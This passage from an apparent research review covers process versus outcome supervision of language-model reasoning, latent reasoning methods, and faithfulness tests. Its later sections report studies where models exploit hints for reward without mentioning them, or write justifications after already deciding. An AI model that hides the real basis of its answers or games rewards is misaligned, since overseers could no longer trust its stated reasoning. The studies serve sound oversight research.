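Even without the step tokens, the looped design scored a point higher than CODI with SIM-CoT's targets, and the tokens added another 6.7 points. A separate decoder did equally well at this size, but on GPT-2 it scored 35.5% against 44.1% for the direct method. Depth mattered even more than supervision. Models trained with two, four and six loops scored 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0%. Narrow blocks also lowered the score. A model trained with one position per step reached only 49.7%, while five positions were enough for 67.5%.

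A model of the same size that wrote out its steps scored 71.5%. LOTUS's reasoning took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written equations. Reading the question and writing the answer took about the same time in both models, so LOTUS was 2.1 times as fast overall.

LOTUS takes less time than writing out the solution but uses more computation. It updates 150 positions six times, for 900 updates in total, whereas the written solutions are about 28 tokens long. Fan and colleagues timed one question at a time, which leaves a graphics processor with spare capacity. On a busy server, the extra computation would probably slow it down more. LOTUS is also limited by its fixed number of blocks. Six are enough for 99% of GSM8K solutions, but the model has to write out the remaining steps of longer ones. Fan and colleagues tested only mathematics.

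LOTUS gives the developer tighter control than SIM-CoT because every token of a step has its own position. The step loss applies only after the last loop, so it doesn't prescribe what the model computes in earlier loops. The step labels don't fully determine the final states either. Fan and colleagues searched the hidden states for numbers that appear only in an alternative valid solution. In 64% of cases, the number was among the five most probable tokens at one or more of the 150 positions. Some matches would occur by chance across that many positions, but random numbers received far lower probabilities.

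### Rewarding every loop without naming its content

Step targets require worked solutions. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, instead keep the right-or-wrong reward of the DeepSeek approach and apply it at more points in a looped model. They worked with Ouro, whose developers had gained little from reinforcement learning. Williams and Tureci attribute this to the standard objective, which uses only the prediction after the last loop, so the gradient reaches earlier loops only through the later ones.

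Their method, called RLTT (Reward Latent Thought Trajectories), includes the predictions that Ouro can make after each of its loops. For one attempt with advantage $A$, and leaving out the averaging over tokens and attempts, the update follows

$$A\sum_{j}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln P_\theta^{(t)}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j}),\qquad \sum_t\omega_t=1,$$

where $P_\theta^{(t)}$ is the prediction after loop $t$. The weights $\omega_t$ can come from Ouro's own probabilities of stopping at each loop, though equal or steadily rising weights work about as well. Suppose again that four loops give "49" probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The standard objective includes only the last figure. RLTT also pushes up the 0.2 and the 0.6, which teaches the model to settle on a rewarded token sooner.

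Both methods trained on the same mathematics problems. The results for the larger Ouro model, with 2.6 billion parameters, were:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.6% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 18.7% | 19.7% | 38.4% |

Part of this gain comes from RLTT's shorter responses, since the tests cut responses off at 3,072 tokens or fewer. Before this training, increasing the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens raised Ouro's MATH-500 score from 38.4% to 79.6%. Williams and Tureci found that RLTT stayed ahead throughout that range, but R1-Zero's limit was 16 times higher, and the advantage of finishing early could shrink at that limit. RLTT also needs more memory to store the predictions from every loop, and the experiments did not use Ouro's ability to stop looping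 early on easy tokens.

The reward is denser than GRPO's but no better at distinguishing good loops from bad ones. All four loops receive the same advantage, so the flawed pens trace would reinforce "104" at every loop. A person specifies the answer key and the loop weights, but not what any loop should work out. Williams and Tureci describe an alternative, LSRL, that judges the content. It turns each intermediate state of Huginn into text and has GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, score it. Ren, who published the method in 2025, reported gains of 4.27% on GSM8K and 2.06% on another mathematics set. LSRL again requires extra computation to decode every state, and it has the usual risks of a learned judge.

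### Giving a hidden state a safety label

People can also attach meaning to hidden states without describing any steps. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that refuse a harmful request but produce harmful material in the reasoning before the refusal. Its method, CRAFT, takes the hidden state at the last token of the model's written reasoning and projects it to a shorter vector $z$.

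In the first phase, CRAFT trains on reasoning traces labelled safe, unsafe or "rethink", the last for cases that are not clearly harmful but need a second look. The loss moves $z$ towards the centre of the safe region and away from the centre of the unsafe one, with the rethink region between them. A small scorer learns to estimate from $z$ the probability $p_z$ that the reasoning is safe. The second phase is reinforcement learning with three rewards. One favours hidden states near the safe centre, and another favours final responses that an outside evaluator considers safe, with probability $p_y$. The remaining reward is for agreement between the two scores:

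$$R_{\text{cons}}=1-|p_z-p_y|.$$

A polite refusal with $p_y=0.95$ that follows reasoning with $p_z=0.3$ would earn an agreement reward of only 0.35.

Luo and colleagues tested two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with prompts designed to elicit harmful content. On scales where 0 is safest and 1 is worst, average scores fell from 0.65 to 0.12 for written reasoning and from 0.44 to 0.04 for final responses. Average performance on mathematics and programming rose slightly. On the smaller model, removing the first phase, which also disabled both rewards based on hidden states, raised the overall score from 0.10 to 0.42. Removing only the reward for safe responses raised it to 0.28. So the training signal from hidden states affected what this model wrote.

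Luo and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training cannot converge to a model with a large gap between $p_z$ and $p_y$. One assumption is that the hidden state can always shift slightly without changing the model's outputs. In that case, training could bring the two scores closer together while leaving the written reasoning the same. The proof therefore shows that the two scores agree, but the experiments are better evidence that the reasoning became safer.

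With CRAFT, a person specifies which kinds of reasoning count as safe. In this study, a model labeled its own traces, and a safety classifier then checked the labels. CRAFT doesn't supervise anything unrelated to safety, such as whether the model calculates 17 × 6 as 102 or 104. *Right Makes Might* (2026) draws the same contrast between safety and reasoning performance. Its method rewards correct attempts for having similar hidden states at a chosen position. This requires even less from people, who supply the answer key but don't specify what the shared state should represent.

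### A readable step may not be a used one

SIM-CoT and LOTUS make hidden steps easier to read, but a model doesn't have to use a readable step to reach its answer. Suppose a decoder recovers "17 × 6 = 102" from $z_1$. The model might have used that product to reach its answer of 49, or it might have reached 49 another way, with the product in $z_1$ only because training on the step loss put it there. The decoded text would be the same in both cases.

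An intervention can distinguish the two cases. We can run the model on a version of the problem with 18 boxes, save its $z_1$, and use that vector in place of $z_1$ in the original run. If later computation relies on the product, it should now start from 108 and give (108 − 4) / 2 = 52. If the answer stays at 49, the product was readable in $z_1$ but did not affect the answer.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) runs two separate tests. It first compares latent vectors with written steps, then alters the vectors to see whether the output changes predictably. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats the latent steps as variables in a causal model. It replaces them one at a time to test whether each is necessary, and stops the reasoning early to see when the right answer is first available.

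*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports a swap much like the one with the boxes. The two problems in each pair had the same last input but different intermediate values, and so different answers. The researchers replaced the hidden state at one position in the first problem with the state from the second, and counted how often the model switched to the second problem's answer.

| Position of the swap | Switched to the other answer |
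|---|---|
| Marker before the first latent step | 90.1% |
| First latent step | 80.1% |
| Second latent step | 71.5% |
| Fifth latent step | 0.5% |
| Sixth latent step | 0% |

The early positions clearly influenced the answer, but the strongest effect came before the first latent step, so the model had already done important computation while processing the problem. By the fifth step, a swap made almost no difference, perhaps because the model could still use the earlier positions through attention. A swap also replaces the whole vector, including anything else it encodes about the other problem, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the intermediate value alone was responsible.

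With both losses, the first choice of LOTUS's output layer matched the worked solution at 70.9% of the scored positions. With the answer loss alone, this fell to 9.4%, yet the model still solved 63.3% of the problems, so readable steps were unnecessary for most of its correct answers. The step loss raised accuracy, but it may have done this by training better weights, without the model relying on each readable token when it answers.

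In another test, Fan and colleagues took the finished model and cut each block from 25 positions to one, keeping only the position trained on the first token of each step. Accuracy fell substantially, to 51.4%, so the other positions mattered, but it stayed well above the 38.3% of a model trained to answer directly. Because the test removed whole positions, it cannot show whether the model used the particular numbers that a reader would find in them.

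A separate decoder adds a further complication because it may compute some of the text itself instead of reading it from the latent vector. In the version of LOTUS with a separate decoder, the decoder correctly predicted 84.3% of the step tokens when given the correct earlier tokens, as in training, but only 64.5% when it had to continue from its own output. So a reader who sees "17 × 6 = 102" in the decoder's output can't be sure that the product was in the latent vector. Even if it was, changing it would affect the answer only if later computation used it.

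## Whether step labels teach more than final answers do

Step labels take more work to produce than an answer key, whether the steps are written or hidden, so they are worth producing only if they teach a model something that final answers would not. It has been proved that they do so for at least one family of problems.

### A problem with no partial credit

Suppose a model receives 20 random bits and has to output the parity of a certain subset of them, meaning whether the subset contains an odd or an even number of ones. The subset is not given to the model, so there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ candidates. Under outcome supervision, the model receives only the bits and the final label.

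Training usually works because a nearly right guess scores a little better than a poor one, and the weights can follow the improvement. Parity removes that help. Write the parity of a subset $S$ as $\chi_S(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}x_i}$. For any two different subsets,

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_T(x)]=0.$$

The product of two parities is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, and this parity is odd as often as it is even. If the true subset has ten bits, a guess that contains nine of them therefore matches the labels half the time, just like a guess that contains none. The gradient therefore provides almost no information about which bits are in the true subset.

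With step labels, the learner also sees the running parity after each bit in the subset. If the subset is bits 3, 8, 15 and 17, and they hold 1, 0, 1 and 1 in one example, the labels are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each label after the first depends on only two bits, the previous label and one new input. The learner has at most 20 candidates for the new input at each step, so it can find the whole subset with at most 80 comparisons instead of a million.

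Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their input has $d$ bits and the unknown subset has $d/2$. Their labels form a tree instead of a chain, giving the parity of each pair of bits, then of each pair of pairs, up to the whole subset. With these labels, a simple recurrent network reaches any error rate $\epsilon>0$ in a number of gradient updates that grows polynomially with $d$ and $1/\epsilon$, whereas without them its error stays close to one half, which is no better than guessing, unless the number of updates grows exponentially with $d$. This is because the number of updates in their bound grows exponentially with the number of earlier values each prediction depends on, which is two with the labels and $d/2$ without.

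The positive result assumes a very wide network in which training changes only the weights that update the hidden state. During training the network also receives the true earlier labels, but in use it has to rely on its own predictions. Wies and colleagues show that this mismatch does limited damage, since the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If seven steps each go wrong 1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 7% of the time. The negative result covers only full gradient descent, which averages over all the data before each update. Other researchers have shown that the usual variant, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting weights.

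The gap also appeared in practice. A Transformer about the size of BERT, an early language model from Google, learned the 32-bit problem easily with step labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps.

Wies and colleagues extend the theorem to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, by labelling each logic gate of a circuit that solves it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these problems include some that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from final answers alone.

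These strong results come from labels that give away much of the solution. Whoever writes the labels must already know the subset or the circuit, so nobody could supply them for a problem that nobody can solve. The labels also give the correct value at every step, whereas a process reward model only indicates whether a step is right. For a single bit this makes no difference, because knowing that a value is wrong identifies the right one. But learning that "17 × 6 = 104" is wrong does not identify the correct product.

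### How much data, and how much computation

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. In their setting, an agent takes $H$ steps and each step earns a reward, but the dataset records only the total:

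$$R=\sum_{h=1}^{H}r^*(s_h,a_h),$$

where $s_h$ is the state at step $h$, $a_h$ is the action and $r^*$ is the true reward. The learner looks for a reward function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals, then uses it as if someone had labelled every step. For any policy $\pi$, meaning any rule for choosing actions, the error in its estimated total reward is at most on the order of

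$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions considered, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a given state and how often the dataset contains it.

Earlier analyses compared the probabilities of whole attempts under the new policy and in the dataset, which can differ enormously. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the dataset contains a certain action half the time and the new policy takes it 90% of the time. If the choices are independent and the state records only the step number, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the dataset's is 1.8 for one step. For an attempt that takes the action every time, the ratio is $1.8^{20}$, about 127,000.

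It is surprising that totals are enough, because a learned reward could be too high at one step and too low at a later one and still add up correctly. The proof relies on attempts that reach the same state from different beginnings and continue to different endings. If the learned reward for a beginning is wrong, some of those endings won't cancel the error, and the learned rewards for those attempts won't add up to the correct totals.

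The parity problem shows why this theorem and the one by Wies and colleagues can both be true. A wrong subset matches 30 random final labels with probability $2^{-30}$, so the chance that any of the million wrong subsets matches all 30 is below 0.1%, and 30 examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. Likewise, the bound of Jia and colleagues depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, and $\ln(1{,}048{,}576)$ is about 14. But their theorem assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting function, which might mean trying a million. Parity without noise can be solved quickly, because each example is a linear equation and a few dozen equations can be solved by elimination, but gradient descent on a neural network doesn't find this method. Step labels can therefore save a lot of computation even when the final answers already contain all the information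 needed.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably reflects the limits of current algorithms. Even if they are right, developers still have to train with those algorithms.

Their theorem also fits language models less closely than its title suggests. If the state is all the text so far, two solutions that begin differently can never reach the same state. In discussing a method for learning from preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole attempts, and the exponential factor can return. The guarantee would help more if a model treated different wordings of the same mathematics as one state.

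The score from an answer key isn't a sum of step scores either, which is why the flawed pens trace gets full marks. A developer can make the key fit the theory by assigning the whole reward to the last step, but then the theorem applies only to reaching right answers, not to whether the steps are valid.

The same distinction affects labels made from rollouts. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's advantage, the change it makes to the chance of eventual success, is a good process reward. Maximising it leads to the same best policy as the outcome reward, whereas using the chance of success as the reward can lead to a worse one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving the pens problem at the start, 10% after "17 × 6 = 104", 95% after "104 − 6 = 98" and 100% after it divides. The advantages are −0.40, +0.85 and +0.05. The wrong subtraction gets the largest reward because it makes a correct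 final answer much more likely.

### How quickly an outcome loses track of a step

Outcome data can also be insufficient. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) attributes this to later steps obscuring the effect of earlier ones. A mistake may follow a good step, or a correction may follow a bad one, so the final result gradually stops depending on the early steps.

To measure this, Emadi compares two hypotheses, that step $t$ was good and that it was bad. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the states are just after the step under the two hypotheses, and let $\eta$, below 1, be the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. To tell the hypotheses apart with total error $\epsilon$, from outcomes alone, a learner needs at least

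$$n\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

attempts, as long as the signal at the end is weak. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps that remain. Turned round, a budget of $n$ attempts can reach back roughly

$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps. With a million attempts and $\Delta^2=0.1$, the horizon is about 110 steps if $\eta=0.9$ but only about 32 if $\eta=0.7$. Doubling the number of attempts at $\eta=0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps.

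In a simple case, reasoning is either on track or off track, and each step switches it from one to the other with probability $p$. Then $\eta=(1-2p)^2$, which is about 0.90 when $p$ is 2.5% and about 0.71 when $p$ is 8%.

Additional attempts from the same starting point help less than independent attempts would, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their results is 0.1, a group of any size is worth at most ten independent attempts. A label partway through the reasoning works better, because the signal's decay starts over from that point. Emadi finds that when every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced labels work best for the step that is hardest to evaluate. So even where labels on final answers are not enough, a developer may not have to label every step.

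Emadi says that Jia and colleagues' theorem does not cover this setting, because the coverage term grows exponentially with the number of steps. Emadi's own theorem does not cover parity, because an error in a running parity always reverses the final answer if the later steps are correct. The error's effect does not fade, so $\eta$ is 1, and gradient descent struggles with parity for a reason other than fading.

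The bound depends heavily on the assumption that every step blurs the signal, and nobody can measure $\eta$ directly in a language model. It also assumes that the learner has to judge a step from outcomes alone, but a trained model can already reject 17 × 6 = 104 without outcome data. That may be part of the reason DeepSeek could improve R1-Zero on very long responses with rewards for answers. The horizon should matter most for steps that a model can't already judge.

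### When answer labels teach a model to check steps

If a model can use existing knowledge to judge steps, training on outcomes might strengthen that ability. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September with a method called TIPS. A model reads someone else's solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step and then judges whether the whole solution is right. The reward depends only on that final judgment, not on the step labels. But a model that checks the steps carefully should judge the whole solution correctly more often, so training should favour careful checking.

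Let $Z$ be the model's written thoughts, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $h$ the model's internal representation before it starts to write. With $P_e$ as the error rate on outcomes, the analysis gives

$$I(Z;Y\mid h)\ \ge\ H(D\mid h)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,h).$$

The left side is the information about step correctness that the thoughts add. On the right, $H(D\mid h)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes anything, $H_b(P_e)$ is the binary entropy of the model's error rate, and $H(D\mid Y,h)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain given the true step labels. If the first term is 1 bit, the model errs 10% of the time and the last term is 0.1 bits, the thoughts must add at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about step correctness. At an error rate of 30%, this minimum falls to about 0.02 bits.

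The guarantee weakens if the model can guess the outcome from superficial clues, if training doesn't make its outcome judgments accurate, or if valid steps don't determine whether the task succeeded. A weak model may also fail to put what it knows into step-by-step reasoning. Even under good conditions, a model could satisfy the bound without being able to find the error in a solution, because when step labels determine the outcome, knowing that there is an error somewhere already counts as information about the steps.

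The experiments are therefore better evidence that TIPS models find errors. ProcessBench tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions with only outcome labels. OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. With an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size, TIPS scored 77.7, compared with 61.7 for a method that used labels from rollouts.

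Another method that used outcome labels had done much worse. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier to predict whether the final answer will be correct, then looks for steps where the verifier's confidence drops. When Fan, Cong and colleagues trained it on the same instruction-tuned model with the same amount of data, it scored 28.6. With 197,000 solutions it reached only 45.3. This supports Jia and colleagues' suspicion that algorithms account for much of the gap, since the two methods learned differently from the same kind of labels. It doesn't show that the model learned to check mathematics from outcome labels alone, because the starting model could already do a fair amount of it.

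The gains were smaller for agents that use tools over several turns. Accuracy at finding the first error rose from 42.5% to 45.0% for the instruction-tuned model and from 43.7% to 49.1% for the reasoning model. That fits the analysis, because an agent can take a poor step and still complete its task.

### Right answers from unsound steps

TIPS trains judges, but the dispute is mainly about models that solve problems. For these models, accuracy must be distinguished from soundness, which is whether the written steps are valid.

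*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), one of the earliest comparisons, measured the accuracy of answers and the soundness of reasoning separately. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways, and human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions that ended in the right answer. The table gives the share of those solutions with at least one wrong step. The brackets give the share when both raters had to find an error, then the share when one was enough.

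| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Unsound despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answer checks | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitating worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
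| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |

Answer checks and worked solutions gave similar accuracy, but the model trained on answer checks was much more likely to reach a right answer through a wrong step. The ranges are wide and some overlap, so the exact differences are uncertain.

The model in the last row was given no worked solutions except five examples in its prompt, and nobody labelled its steps, yet its reasoning was much sounder than that of a model trained directly on answer checks. Its reward model had learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Uesato and colleagues found that these predictions agreed more closely with human labels on the steps than with the outcomes the reward model had trained on. One plausible reason is that wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, so a model that predicts answers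 well learns to detect wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset. The term "outcome supervision" is also loose, because it covers both training on answer checks and training on a reward model's predictions of them, and the two produced quite different reasoning.

The 2026 results for small models are more mixed. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same school problems with GRPO. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for very long chains. The paper measured valid reasoning on 45 test questions.

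| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | Not reported |

Step rewards raised accuracy by ten points. But with step rewards alone, only 10 of the 45 solutions were valid as a whole, compared with 18 for answer rewards, contrary to the claim in the abstract that step rewards also make reasoning sounder. Models trained on step rewards alone wrote long chains that repeated or contradicted themselves. These chains could still earn rewards because each calculation was matched separately, without testing whether the steps fit together. Adding a small reward for the answer raised the number of valid solutions to 27. The results suggest that a step reward improves only what it checks, though the sample is too small to rank the mixtures with confidence.

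Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, checked much more about each step. They chose chess, where a program can verify most of what a player might claim. Models first imitated 10,000 analyses in a fixed format, which listed candidate moves, likely continuations and the chance of winning after each. Reinforcement learning followed, either with a reward for the best move and the format or with an extra reward for correct claims in the analysis:

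$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{move}}+\lambda\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

Each $r_k$ scores one kind of claim, $\lambda$ sets the importance of the analysis, and the weights $w_k$ shift during training towards whatever the model still does badly. Kim and colleagues call this verifiable process supervision. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Best move found | Average error in claimed chance of winning | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
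|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Then rewards for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Then rewards for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled the model's accuracy but made its analysis worse. In more than a quarter of positions, it recommended a move that its own figures didn't support. Rewarding the claims as well fixed the analysis but left accuracy almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues report the same pattern on GSM8K, where answer rewards raised accuracy while the intermediate arithmetic and its consistency got worse.

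The chess experiment is the cleanest evidence that answer accuracy and sound reasoning can move in opposite directions. It also limits the case for step labels, since they improved the model's reasoning but not its play. Answer rewards didn't depend on whether the model's claims were true, so it's not surprising that the claims became less sound. It's less clear how much this would happen in ordinary mathematics, where a model needs its intermediate results. The experiment's format also made every claim easy to extract and check, unlike most professional reasoning.

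### What would settle it at frontier scale

Lightman and colleagues compared reward models as judges of finished solutions, and the newer experiments that trained solvers used models far smaller than today's leading ones. A test at frontier scale would start three copies of one base model on the same problems and change only the reward. One copy would get an answer check, another would also get a validity label on every step, and a third would get a label on every tenth step. The labels should come from people or programs that check validity, because labels estimated from rollouts depend on whether the final answers are correct. The answer-only copy should get extra problems and attempts that cost as much as the labels.

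The problems would need to vary in length, perhaps from 10 steps to 1,000, and include some that the base model never solves in many attempts. Part of the set could be long calculations whose intermediate values a program can check. The rest would have to be proofs and scientific arguments in ordinary prose, assessed by experts who don't know which copy of the model wrote each one and whose judgments are never used in training. The experts would mark the soundness of the reasoning separately for right and wrong answers, over several training runs.

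The theories predict different results. If step labels only make learning more efficient, the answer-only copy should catch up after a moderate amount of extra data, even on long problems. If Emadi's bound applies, the amount of extra data that copy needs should multiply with each added stretch of steps, and the copy with labels on every tenth step should keep most of the benefit. If the obstacle is computation, as in the parity problem, longer training or a better algorithm should help even with the same set of answers. If frontier models behave like the chess players, the copies will end with similar accuracy, and only the experts reading the steps will be able to tell them apart.

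## Whether written steps describe what the model computes

An expert who reads a solution can judge whether its steps are valid, but not whether the model used them. Someone who labels steps to control a model's method needs to know both. If the model had already worked out the answer, 49, in its layers before it wrote "17 × 6 = 102", the labels would correct the written steps but might not change the method.

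Nobody can read a model's computation directly, so researchers test indirectly whether its written steps are faithful to it. They change the steps and check whether the answer changes, or introduce something meant to influence the answer and check whether the steps mention it. They also train models on altered steps to see whether the models still perform well.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

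*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences. The researchers cut it off after each one and made the model answer immediately. On the pens problem, if a model cut off after "17 × 6 = 102" still answers 49, it didn't need to write the other two lines.

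The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions. In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point.

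Larger models also relied less on the written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Models relied less on the reasoning for easier sums, too. It seemed to matter most on problems that a model couldn't solve without it.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not raise accuracy, and they concluded that extra computation alone does not explain why reasoning helps. That result does not hold for some newer models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models on artificial reasoning tasks and found that meaningless filler tokens raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the filler. Some models can therefore do useful computation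 while processing text unrelated to the problem.

Jia and Mu (2026) ran a more recent version of the mistake test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took solutions that ended in the right answer, altered one step and made the model continue. If the altered line reads "17 × 6 = 107", the model can carry on from 107, point out the mistake, or use the correct value, 102, without comment, as in "102 − 4 = 98". The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which Jia and Mu count as following the error. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

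| Benchmark | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 7B trained on R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For the first two models, errors spread more often on harder material. The cleanest evidence comes from within MMLU, where every question has the same format. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in the global facts subject. The automatic labels probably overstate the rate for BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, they put it at 44%, while human annotators put it at 24%, which is still above the annotators' 15% for MMLU.

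One comparison suggests that Gemma used written numbers as working memory. On multi-step arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, but inserting a misleading sentence did so only 18.6% of the time.

A low score is harder to interpret. On GSM8K, Gemma silently ignored 94.5% of the altered steps, which Jia and Mu take as a sign that the text was decorative. But a model that ignores the altered "107" and writes "102 − 4 = 98" may still depend on that written 98. The third model followed few errors on any benchmark, perhaps because it had learned to check its work, which a supervisor would want. Jia and Mu also note that their test measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

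In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the text with the hidden states of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they trained a probe to predict the final answer, forced the model to answer early, and asked a separate model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the text indicated the answer only later. On GPQA's graduate science questions, all three measures started low and improved together.

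Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that even on difficult benchmarks, roughly 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens come after the last change of answer. Not all of this text is padding, because a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so these phrases usually accompanied real uncertainty.

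Models may settle on choices even earlier than on the results of calculations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from hidden states whether a model would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states towards the opposite decision reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning often justified the new choice, so someone grading those steps would be grading a justification for it.

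A label on a step reliably affects how the model reaches its answer only where later computation depends on that step. Elsewhere, training on the label may still change the hidden computation, because the same weights produce it and the written step, but the label doesn't determine how it changes.

### Planting a hint

A chain of thought can influence the answer and still omit something else that influenced it. To test for omissions, researchers ask a question twice, the second time with a hint such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the reasoning should mention the hint.

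*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), it used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Training on outcomes raised disclosure modestly, and then the improvement levelled off. Models that learned to exploit a hint for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

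Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, most of them from late 2025 or early 2026. The hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer, changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

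The rates depended heavily on how the text was judged. The first column below uses Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and the second uses a keyword search followed by a panel of three models.

| Content of the hint | Disclosed, by Sonnet | Disclosed, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
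| What an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

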